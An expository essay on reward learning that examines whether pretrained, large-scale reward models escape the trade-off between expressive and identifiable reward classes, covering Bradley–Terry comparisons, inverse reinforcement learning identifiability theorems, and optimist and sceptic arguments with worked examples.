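# Whether pretraining and scale let reward models be both expressive and identifiable

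## Reward learning and the trade-off between expressive and identifiable rewards

Reward learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their actions, or from which of two things they prefer, and to represent it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A more expressive method can represent more reward functions, so it is more likely to include the right one, but more of them will also fit the same data, which makes the right one harder to identify. Researchers disagree about whether reward models built on large pretrained networks escape this trade-off, or whether pretraining only determines, without anyone observing it, which of the reward functions that fit the data is learned.

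A method's reward class is the set of reward functions it can return. Expressiveness is how many different rewards the class contains, and so how likely it is to contain the true one. Identifiability is whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the true reward, up to differences that do not matter.

### Rewards from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older branch of the field, takes an expert's behaviour and looks for a reward under which that behaviour would be the best available. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward and searches for a good policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition law that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between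 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a driver, the car's position and the traffic make up the state, braking is an action, and the transition law describes how the car and the traffic are likely to move next.

Learning a reward from an expert is appealing because the reward can transfer to new conditions. A policy copied from an expert driver suits the roads the expert drove on, but the correct reward should still apply when the roads change, so engineers can use it to train a new policy.

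*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the reasons why the right reward is hard to identify. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any expert. Rescaling a reward, or adding the same amount to every state, changes no decision. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, describe the same incentives in different units. The more serious problem is that two rewards can make the same actions optimal in the one environment where the learner observed the expert, yet have different consequences in other environments. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and they prove that a small number of well-chosen environments removes it when the learner may pick any transition law. Much of the earlier work used a single environment and chose among the rewards that fitted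 with a heuristic.

### Rewards from comparisons

For language models the data are mostly comparisons. A language model is itself a policy, with prompts as situations and responses as actions. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The standard way to connect those choices to a reward is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

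Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance if the gap is 1 and a 95 per cent chance if it is 3. Training fits r to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

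The learned function r is the reward model. Developers usually start from a base model, a network that has already learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This first stage is called pretraining, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. As the network processes a prompt x and a response y, it computes a long list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state. In the most common design, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small linear layer called the scalar reward head turns the hidden state at the last token into a single number. In symbols, r(x, y) = w · h(x, y), where h contains the features in that hidden state and w contains the head's weights. If training adjusts only w, the reward class contains just the weighted sums of features that the base model already computes. The class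 is far larger if the whole network trains along with the head.

Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The usual objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is to maximise the expected reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the policy in training and π_ref the policy from which it started. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the responses that the new policy gives. It is zero while the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one rarely produced, so it serves as a distance from the starting point (though not a symmetric one). The weight β sets the price of that distance. The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

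π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, which already concedes that its scores elsewhere deserve less trust.

### Two costs of a rich reward class

The simplest expressive class of reward models is a lookup table, which stores an independent number for each response. A table can fit any consistent set of comparisons. If annotators prefer A to B and B to C, the rewards 2, 1 and 0 fit, as do any other three numbers in decreasing order.

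*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of a reward table with entries for three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, and with the third only once. The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the first gap. The single comparison favours the first response with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27. Either way, the best-fitting gap is infinite, because the sigmoid reaches certainty only in the limit. In about a quarter of cases, the table therefore ranks a response with a true reward of 0 infinitely far above the best one. This is overfitting, which is error that comes from having too little data and shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive. With enough further comparisons of the first and third responses, the estimate converges to the true gap of 1.

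If the table also includes a fourth response that nobody compares with any other, its entry never appears in the training loss, so any value fits the data equally well. That entry is non-identifiable, and it remains so even with infinitely many comparisons among the first three responses.

The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the exact condition under which a table of rewards is identifiable. Suppose each response is a dot, and a line joins any two responses that somebody has compared. Once a convention fixes one overall constant, the rewards are identifiable if the lines connect all the dots into a single network. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, applies the same reasoning to language. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never one with the other, the labels don't determine how a poem's reward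 compares with a program's. The rewards would fit the labels equally well if every poem gained ten points. On a prompt that either could answer, the trained policy would choose between them based on that arbitrary offset.

The two failures look the same from the outside, since in both a response gets a bad score. To avoid overfitting, practitioners usually train on the preference data for only one epoch, because the loss on held-out comparisons can get worse after that. This doesn't help with the fourth response, and held-out comparisons from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem because they leave out the same responses.

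Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, separate the two costs in one error bound. For n comparisons, and a class that contains the true reward, it has roughly this form:

squared error in reward gaps on test pairs ≤ constant × (1/λ) × (complexity of the class + a term that shrinks like 1/√n).

The last bracket is the overfitting term, which is larger for richer classes and shrinks as data accumulate. The quantity λ, which they call connectivity, measures how well the comparisons distinguish between rewards. It is the smallest ratio, over any two rewards in the class, of how much they differ on the pairs that annotators compared to how much they differ on the responses that matter at test time. If two rewards agree on every training pair but disagree at test time, λ is zero, and the bound gives no guarantee however large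 n is. For a lookup table, λ is a standard measure of how well the comparisons connect the responses. For a linear head on fixed features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is close to zero when the compared responses hardly differ along some direction in feature space.

Adding rewards to the class cannot reduce its complexity, and it cannot raise λ either, because the minimum is then taken over more pairs of rewards. A richer class can therefore worsen the bound in two ways. The bound describes the worst case, though, and the true reward may be easier to learn than the worst member of the class. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it was not always good when connectivity was high.

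They also measured connectivity on real preferences. They trained four linear heads on the same frozen features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, and tested them all on general instruction-following comparisons from UltraFeedback. Heads trained on two datasets centred on safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, ordered 74.0 and 74.8 per cent of the test pairs correctly. A head trained on SHP, which had much higher connectivity to the test, reached 78.4 per cent, and one trained on UltraFeedback's own comparisons reached 82.2 per cent. Only the training comparisons differed, so the spread comes from them. Connectivity explains only part of the spread. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and did no worse, and UltraFeedback beat SHP with lower connectivity but wider gaps between rewards. The test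 labels came from another reward model, not from people.

### What unlimited data leave open

How much freedom remains when data never run out depends on what kind of data they are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each data source as a function of the true reward. If two rewards would generate exactly the same data, no quantity of those data can distinguish them. Their theorems describe the indistinguishable rewards for the common sources, in a fixed environment:

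| Data, in unlimited supply | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The full policy of an optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state |
| The full policy of an expert who takes better actions more often, but not always | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that keep the average the same |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour, of any length | Only the reward for transitions that cannot happen |
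| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories from a starting state | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the reward for transitions that no trajectory reaches |
| Noise-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | The scale of the reward, the reward for impossible transitions and, in some environments, any change that preserves order and keeps zero at zero |

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. Actions can't affect that term, so the best policy stays the same.

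Surprisingly, the table shows that noisy comparisons carry more information than noise-free ones. A judge who never errs prefers A to B whether the reward gap is tiny or enormous, but if a judge prefers A 73 per cent of the time, the gap must be 1. This inference holds only if human error follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The table's result for noisy comparisons also assumes that judges compare every pair of stretches many times. Preference datasets for language models cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so in practice they are much closer to the table with the uncompared fourth entry.

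Some of the remaining freedom in the reward is harmless. Adding a constant f(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x does not change the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards. It does not change the best policy either, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts and treat rewards that differ only by such an f(x) as equivalent. A score of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against interpreting a raw score as an absolute utility.

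Skalse and colleagues turn this into the general criterion that ambiguity is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Most of the data sources they study meet this criterion when the use is finding an optimal policy in the environment that supplied the data. Noise-free comparisons are the main exception. When outcomes are partly random, the best action can depend on how much better one outcome is than another, and these comparisons can leave that undetermined.

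A reward that fits the demonstrations in one environment can be wrong in another. Suppose an action leads to place A or place B with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in both cases. A reward of 101 for A and −99 for B has the same average, so both rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. In a new environment, the same action leads to A nine times out of ten. The true average is still 1, but the other reward now averages 81, and a policy trained on it would give up a lot of true reward to take that action. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any expected rewards one chooses wherever the transition probabilities differ between the two environments, some reward function produces those values in the new environment and still fits the original data perfectly. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, this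 ambiguity disappears, but the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

### The trade-off as a theorem

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) examines the remaining freedom in the reward. Rewards in the paper depend on state and action, and the expert may also have to obey safety limits, such as a cap on the time spent in certain places. In the central case, the expert takes every action with positive probability. When no safety limits are in force, demonstrations then determine the reward up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number per state.

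Under their definition, a learned reward generalises only if every reward that fits the demonstrations produces the same optimal behaviour under each new transition law and safety limit in question. They prove that this holds for all transition laws near the original one, and for arbitrary safety limits, if and only if the data determine the reward up to a single constant. An unrestricted reward class fails this condition whenever there is more than one state, because shaping leaves one number free per state.

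A smaller class can succeed. Let it contain the rewards Φw, where the columns of the matrix Φ are chosen features and w holds their weights, the same form as a linear head on frozen features. Let Ξ be the matrix whose columns span the directions that demonstrations may fail to reveal, namely potential shaping and the costs behind the safety limits. The condition is

rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

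The condition means that no reward in the class except zero is a combination of those hidden directions. Two different rewards in the class therefore never differ only in ways that are undetectable from the demonstrations, so inverse reinforcement learning recovers the true reward exactly. The condition also limits how expressive the class can be. With n states and m actions, a reward has nm free parameters, and shaping accounts for n of them, so a class that meets the condition can have at most nm − n independent features. Checking the condition requires knowing the transition law.

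Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on a grid of 36 cells with four moves, two rewarded cells and two restricted zones. One reward class had 20 features, one for each cell on the edge of the grid, and met the condition. The other had 36 features, one for each cell, and did not meet it. The learner saw the expert's exact behaviour, so lack of data did not affect the results. The table gives the resulting policy's shortfall under the true reward, first with the safety limits in place and then with them lifted.

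| Learner and reward class | Shortfall, limits in place | Shortfall, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, 20 features | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Knows the limits, 36 features | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits, 20 features | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, 36 features | 0.010 | 0.59 |

For the learner that knows the safety limits, the small reward class transfers almost perfectly but the large one does not, because the large class can assign extra reward to the restricted zones. An expert already at the limit would behave the same way if those zones were more attractive, so its behaviour cannot rule out the extra reward. The damage is slight, at 0.0017, and the test changed only the safety limits, not the transition law. The test shows that this extra reward can harm transfer, but gives little idea of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

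### When the true reward is outside the class

The small class did well because it contained the true reward. If a rewarded cell had been in the middle of the grid, no setting of the 20 weights could have expressed it. The theorems assume that the class contains the true reward. When it doesn't, inverse reinforcement learning returns the reward in the class that makes the expert look closest to optimal, and more demonstrations only make the learner settle more firmly on that reward.

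The last two rows of the table come close to this situation. A learner that ignores the safety limits must explain the expert's restraint through reward alone, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suspect that no reward in the class can do this exactly. On this grid, at least, the larger, more expressive class fits about ten times more closely than the smaller one while the limits hold, but it transfers worse, losing twice as much once they are removed.

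Learning rewards from comparisons has a similar problem. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward could have produced. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the preferences did follow a Bradley–Terry model. The learned reward had moved towards the closest Bradley–Terry fit, and no amount of data would remove all of the remaining error.

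A different kind of data can also help, without shrinking the reward class. Demonstrations from two experts who share a reward but act under different transition laws may together identify it when neither expert's demonstrations would alone. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a two-state example in which this identification is fragile. The expert wants to be in the second state, but its actions have no effect on where it goes in the first environment and almost no effect in the second. The rank condition holds, so perfect knowledge of both policies would identify the reward. Yet the exact negative of the true reward explains both experts nearly as well, and a policy trained on it does very badly in a third environment where actions matter. The boundary between overfitting and non-identifiability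 is sharp only with infinite data. With finite data, a reward that is identifiable in principle can still require more demonstrations than anyone will collect.

A reward model made from a language model isn't limited to a short list of hand-picked features and, unlike a lookup table, it tends to generalize between similar responses. *ResponseRank* points out that neural networks tend to be smooth, so if A beats B and C closely resembles B, the network will probably score A above C as well. Such a model also scores the uncompared fourth response, often sensibly. Where the comparisons don't determine that score, it depends on the design of the network, the details of training and the pretraining prior, which is the tendency, inherited from the base model, to learn some rewards rather than others that fit the preference data equally well. Two base models with different tendencies could therefore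 produce different rewards from the same comparisons. Similarly, Skalse and colleagues argue that when deployment involves states very different from those in training, the learned reward will depend mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm.

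## The case that pretraining escapes the trade-off

A reward model gets much of its inductive bias from pretraining. Optimists hold that this bias is good enough to remove the trade-off, so that training will return the right reward, or one close to it, even if the reward class contains almost anything people might want. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives a common short version of this argument, which is that developers usually build reward models by fine-tuning large language models because these already contain the "requisite semantic understanding".

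The case combines four arguments, from research on text classification, generalisation theory, the supervision of strong models by weak ones, and robotics. Most of the researchers' own claims are weaker than the combined case. Two of the main papers are not about reward learning, and the only author who covers every step from prediction to human values gives that route about a 10 per cent chance of working.

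### Fine-tuning uses few directions

The error bound of Pukdee and colleagues gets worse as the reward class becomes more complex, and a network with billions of parameters looks extremely complex. Optimists reply that adapting a pretrained network to a new task requires adjusting it in only a few directions, and that the error from limited data depends on the number of those directions, not on the parameter count. If both claims are true, a reward class can be enormous and still generalise from a modest set of comparisons.

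Early evidence came from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Instead of adjusting all the weights of a network, they wrote them as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random map that spreads those d numbers over the whole network. Training changes only z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed only 207 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, from about 3,700 examples. The smaller and older BERT-Base needed 1,608. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a model from scratch and measured it along the way, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept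 falling, although pretraining never used those tasks' data. Larger models generally needed fewer numbers than smaller ones.

They also derived a bound in which the gap between training error and test error is at most of order √(d/m), for m examples, however many weights the network has. The bound covers only networks trained through z, and nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a small space. The 90 per cent threshold is also loose. If full fine-tuning gets 85 per cent of the answers right, a network needs only 76.5 per cent to meet it.

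A designer can prevent overfitting by removing functions from the class, or by keeping them all and favouring some over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the second approach a soft inductive bias. His running example is a high-order polynomial fitted with a penalty Σ γʲwⱼ² on its coefficients, with γ > 1, so the penalty rises steeply with the power j. The fit is a straight line when the data lie on one, and it uses higher-order terms only as far as the data require. In his simulations, a penalised 15th-order polynomial did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one at every sample size.

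A standard bound makes this precise. Let P(h) be the weight that a prior, fixed before the data arrive, gives to a function h. For n examples and an error rate between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n].

The size of the class does not appear in the bound. With 10,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the last term is 0.19 if the prior gives the learned function a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If the prior is spread evenly over 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions, the term is 5.9, and the bound guarantees nothing. Pretraining can supply the concentrated prior, and Wilson cites evidence that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simple functions. He calls the word "trade-off" a misnomer, though he means the textbook trade-off between a model too rigid to fit the data and one too sensitive to them. *GRAM* (2025) applies a related idea by training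 reward models on unlabelled data as well as human comparisons.

This argument addresses only overfitting. The last term of the bound shrinks to zero as n grows, and the guarantee holds only for new examples from the same source. Two rewards that agree on every pair from that source have the same error there, however much they differ elsewhere. To rule out non-identifiability as well, any two rewards that lie within the few directions fine-tuning uses and agree on the comparisons would also have to agree on the outputs that matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's rank condition guarantees something similar for hand-picked features, but nobody chooses the directions that fine-tuning uses in a network.

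Low intrinsic dimension is, if anything, a reason to doubt that the reward model is identifiable. A randomly placed line in three-dimensional space almost never meets another line, but it nearly always meets a plane. By the same geometry, if a random 207-dimensional slice usually contains a good solution, the good solutions must extend in nearly all of the network's other dimensions. Many of these solutions may compute the same function, but not all of them do. Wilson describes paths of near-zero training loss that connect separately trained networks, and the networks along such a path make different predictions on test inputs.

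### Pretraining text is evidence about people

A bias towards simple functions gives little reason to expect the right reward in cases the comparisons don't cover, since what people want may not be simple. Optimists therefore need the pretraining prior to be both concentrated and informed about what people want. They argue that it is informed because people wrote the pretraining text, and a network can't predict reviews, apologies, advice columns and arguments well without modelling what people praise, regret and ask for. If rewards that match this model are then easier for fine-tuning to reach than rewards that don't, the prior favours rewards that reflect what people want.

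In Bayesian terms, suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂ give every observed comparison the same probability. Then

P(r₁ | comparisons) / P(r₂ | comparisons) = P(r₁) / P(r₂),

and no number of further comparisons of the same kind will change the ratio. With even odds, the choice between them is a coin toss. If pretraining has moved the odds to 10,000 to 1 in favour of the true reward, the tie hardly matters. The labels may leave the offset between poems and code open, but somewhere in the pretraining text people have complained about getting a poem when they asked for a program.

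Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models on votes from public forums, treating the answer with more net upvotes as the preferred one, and tested them on general benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Guessing would score about 50.

| Benchmark | Votes from Quora | Votes from Reddit | Votes from all StackExchange boards | Votes from the StackExchange mathematics board |
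|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (PPE) | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Correct answers (PPE) | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 |

The model trained on votes on mathematics answers did about as well on general preferences as the one trained on every board, even though those votes never compare a safe reply with a dangerous one, or two pieces of travel advice. Something other than the labels must explain this, and pretraining is the obvious candidate. But the Reddit model started from the same base and scored close to chance on human preferences, so the choice of comparisons still mattered a great deal.

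Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned forum-trained models on three datasets of human preferences, with 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons. The improvement was larger with fewer comparisons and exceeded 10 per cent on some tasks. This pattern is expected if forum training reduces overfitting. A benefit from reducing non-identifiability would not shrink as more comparisons of the same kind were added.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make the strongest theoretical claim. They prove that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, equivalent to one learned by inverse reinforcement learning from a fixed set of demonstrations. They assume writers are experts who choose y in context x with probability proportional to exp(Q(x, y)/α), where Q is the long-run value of the choice and α sets how random the expert is. Q then equals α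 · log π(y|x) plus a constant for each context, so the model's probabilities reveal the values that would explain the text.

But such values explain how people write, which differs from what they want to read or have done for them. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes one consequence. When a token's reward is its log-probability under a model fine-tuned on good writing, the most probable token always scores highest, and training on that reward pushes the text towards triviality.

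Of the four arguments, this one addresses non-identifiability most directly, because it adds a second kind of data. It succeeds if two further conditions hold: people write differently depending on which of the remaining rewards is right, and fine-tuning carries that information into the reward. The first is doubtful for outputs unlike anything people have discussed. The second may not hold, because gradient descent from pretrained weights need not behave like Bayes' rule.

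### The network already represents the concept

The elicitation hypothesis is one possible explanation of how the information gets into the reward. According to this hypothesis, a large model already has an internal representation of what people intend, so preference labels only have to pick out that concept from the others, not teach it.

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives an early version of this argument. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the facts about its trees, but finding the trees in it would be hard. Neural networks trained on images, by contrast, often represent "tree" with a single neuron or a simple direction in their activations. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever about the tree matters to things far away from it. He argues that any predictor with limited resources will find such summaries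 useful. He thinks human values may also be a natural abstraction, and puts the chance that predictive training yields a simple representation of them at about 70 per cent. A second learner with access to that representation could score well on human feedback just by using it.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) use the same idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to explain why a strong model might outperform the weaker model that labels its training data, as it did in most of their experiments. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code follows the user's instructions. The weaker model's job is then to "elicit what the strong model already knows".

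A theorem by Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, shows how many labelled samples this could save. They represent a prompt and response as a vector with d entries, and the part of the reward for one task as a function of a single hidden direction. They assume pretraining has found an s-dimensional subspace that contains this direction, but has not identified the direction itself. Under further assumptions about the data and the weak model, about s^1.5 labelled samples are enough to find the direction, while a learner without the subspace needs at least about d. If d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is 1,000 samples compared with at least 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

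This result also reduces the amount of data needed, so it addresses overfitting. Nearly all the theorem's training inputs lie inside the subspace, so their labels provide almost no information about any part of the reward outside it. The theorem avoids this non-identifiability by assuming that the true direction has no such part.

Without that assumption, the hypothesis addresses non-identifiability only if the intended concept is the easiest to pick out among all those that fit the labels. A model that represents what would help the user probably also represents what an annotator would approve of. The two differ only where annotators make mistakes, and labels affected by those mistakes favour the annotator's approval. Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited training data their strong model should imitate its weak supervisor perfectly, including its errors. Unlike overfitting, this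 problem would get worse with more data of the same kind. Wentworth thinks the method needs labels good enough to indicate human values but too noisy to reveal the process that produced them, and he doubts that such a range of label quality has to exist. He gives this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working even if the model has the needed representation.

There is fairly good evidence that the representation exists. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the hidden states of ordinary language models such as Llama and Mistral distinguish good reasoning from bad with high accuracy. But the representation may not be as simple as Wentworth hopes. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a strong model's frozen final activations, using correct labels, and it averaged 72 per cent accuracy on a set of language tasks, against 82 per cent for fine-tuning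 the whole network. Such classifiers also get their labels from someone who knows the target, so their success shows that the concept is available, not that preference training would select it.

How the reward is read out of the network also matters. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) compares the usual scalar head with an implicit reward computed from the language model's own probabilities. The implicit reward depends more on superficial cues in the wording and often generalises worse. If a base model's knowledge were enough to determine the reward, such a small design choice should make little difference.

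### Failures shrink with scale

Optimists can grant most of these difficulties but argue that the failures seen so far happened because models misread an image, missed a factual error or lost track of a long answer. Larger models make these mistakes less often, so the failures should keep declining.

The clearest statements of this case come from research on robots. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) rewarded a simulated robot using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. The paper attributed every failure to known limits of such models. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models gave more accurate rewards.

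For language, Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, and the trend depended on the kind of test. On answers with planted errors, or fluent answers that missed the point, the loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by a roughly constant fraction. On questions with a checkable answer, larger models improved on more of the tests than smaller ones did. Tests of subjective preferences showed no trend.

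Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models may score fluent but wrong answers too highly because they have too little training data. If so, the problem is overfitting, and scale is the right remedy. The missing trend on subjective preferences is harder to classify. They attribute it to human and AI judges favouring longer and richer answers, while the reward model becomes more neutral about style as it scales. On that reading, the test is biased and the larger model no longer shares the bias. It is equally possible that the judges do prefer richer answers and the model has moved away from what they want. Accuracy figures can't show which explanation is right, because the question is which reward is the true one.

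The trend would extend to non-identifiability only if greater capability changed the reward that training selects, not just how accurately the model computes it. Rocamonde and colleagues don't claim this. They expect some problems to persist with better models because a short description may not fully specify what the person intends, and they expect that risk to grow as tasks become more complex.

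### What the view predicts

Everyone expects better base models to raise accuracy on held-out comparisons, including those who think pretraining only hides the ambiguity. Higher accuracy therefore wouldn't help settle whether pretraining escapes the trade-off. The combined view also makes riskier predictions, about outputs that the comparisons don't cover.

| Test | Prediction if pretraining escapes the trade-off | Result that would count against it |
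|---|---|---|
| Optimise a policy hard against the learned reward | Larger reward models withstand more optimisation before the true reward falls, with the same comparisons | The true reward still falls, at a point that scale barely moves |
| Train several reward models on the same comparisons | They agree on new kinds of output, and agree more as base models improve | They match on held-out pairs and diverge under distribution shift |
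| Train on labels that are narrow, easy or partly wrong | The reward follows what people meant where the labels stop or err | The reward follows the labels' errors or a superficial cue |
| Specify a robot's task in words | A sufficiently capable model fills in what the description leaves out | Capable models fill it in differently, or wrongly |
| Compare policies trained on different rewards that fit | The policies are about equally good by the true reward | Some of them are much worse |

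Agreement between reward models is weaker evidence than passing any of the other tests. Base models learn from much the same text, so reward models built on them could agree because pretraining led them all to the true reward or because it gave them all the same mistake. Disagreement is more informative, because when two reward models rank the same outputs differently, at most one can be right.

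## The case that pretraining only moves the ambiguity

Sceptics can accept nearly all of the optimists' evidence, including the evidence that pretrained networks learn from few comparisons, that they represent much of what people want, and that larger ones make fewer mistakes. But sceptics see no reason to trust the reward that pretraining favours in the cases that the comparisons leave open.

### The argument in four steps

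1. Some rewards differ from each other but give the same probability to every comparison that the data source can produce. They have the same training loss and the same expected loss on held-out pairs.
2. The comparisons therefore can't decide between these rewards. Something else has to, such as the pretrained features, the starting weights or the optimiser. Together these act as a prior.
3. A different base model brings a different prior, so it can lead to a different reward that fits exactly as well.
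4. Uncertainty about which reward is right has become uncertainty about which base model to trust, and the comparisons don't settle that either.

The first two steps of the argument are mathematical. The third is only a possibility until someone measures how much base models differ. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, because it fails if there are good reasons other than the comparisons to trust one base model's prior.

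Surveys with missing answers have the same problem. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, divides the unknowns into a part φ that the data determine and a part λ that has no effect on the data once φ is fixed. Data never change an analyst's beliefs about λ given φ, just as further comparisons never change the odds between two rewards that fit them equally well. Gustafson's example is an HIV survey of 787 people, with 699 negative tests, 52 positive tests and 36 missing results. The rate in the sample is 6.6 per cent if nobody with a missing result has HIV and 11.2 per cent if all of them do. It is 6.9 per cent if they have HIV at the same rate as those with results, and 8.9 per cent if half of them have it. The range would be just as wide in a survey of a million people with the same share of missing results.

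Gustafson notes that data can still help with λ when φ limits the values λ can take. If only three results had been missing, the assumption about them would hardly have mattered. With rewards too, the harm from a question the comparisons don't settle depends on how wide a range of answers they still allow.

### An example with two features

Suppose the reward for an answer depends only on its accuracy a and its length l, so that r = w_a·a + w_l·l. In each training pair, the more accurate answer is also longer, and it leads by the same amount d on both features. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose it with probability σ((w_a + w_l)d), so even unlimited data can determine only the sum of the weights. If that sum is 2, the weights (w_a, w_l) could be (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) or even (5, −3), and all would fit the data perfectly.

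Suppose base model A represents an answer by the features (3a, l) and base model B by (a, 3l), where a is the answer's accuracy and l is its length. A linear head on either model can express any weighted sum of accuracy and length, so both have the same reward class. The models differ only in which feature has the larger scale.

Training starts with the head's weights v at zero. For each comparison, gradient descent changes them in proportion to

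(1 − p) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where h contains the base model's features and p is the probability that the current reward gives to the annotator's choice. With base model A, the difference in features is always a multiple of (3, 1). It has a minus sign when an annotator picks the worse answer, but it stays on the same line. The head therefore ends at c(3, 1) for some number c. The accuracy feature already contains a factor of 3, so the weight on accuracy itself is 3 × 3c = 9c, and the weight on length is c. They must add up to 2, so c = 0.2 and the weights are 1.8 and 0.2. Base model B gives the mirror image.

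| | Base model A | Base model B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (3a, l) | (a, 3l) |
| Head after training | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6) |
| Resulting weights on accuracy and length | (1.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 1.8) |
| Reward gap on a training pair with d = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Score of a long wrong answer (a = 0, l = 3) | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Score of a short right answer (a = 1, l = 0) | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The two reward models have identical losses on the training pairs and on any held-out pairs of the same kind. On the new pair, the first predicts that annotators will choose the short, correct answer 77 per cent of the time, while the second predicts they will choose it less than 1 per cent of the time.

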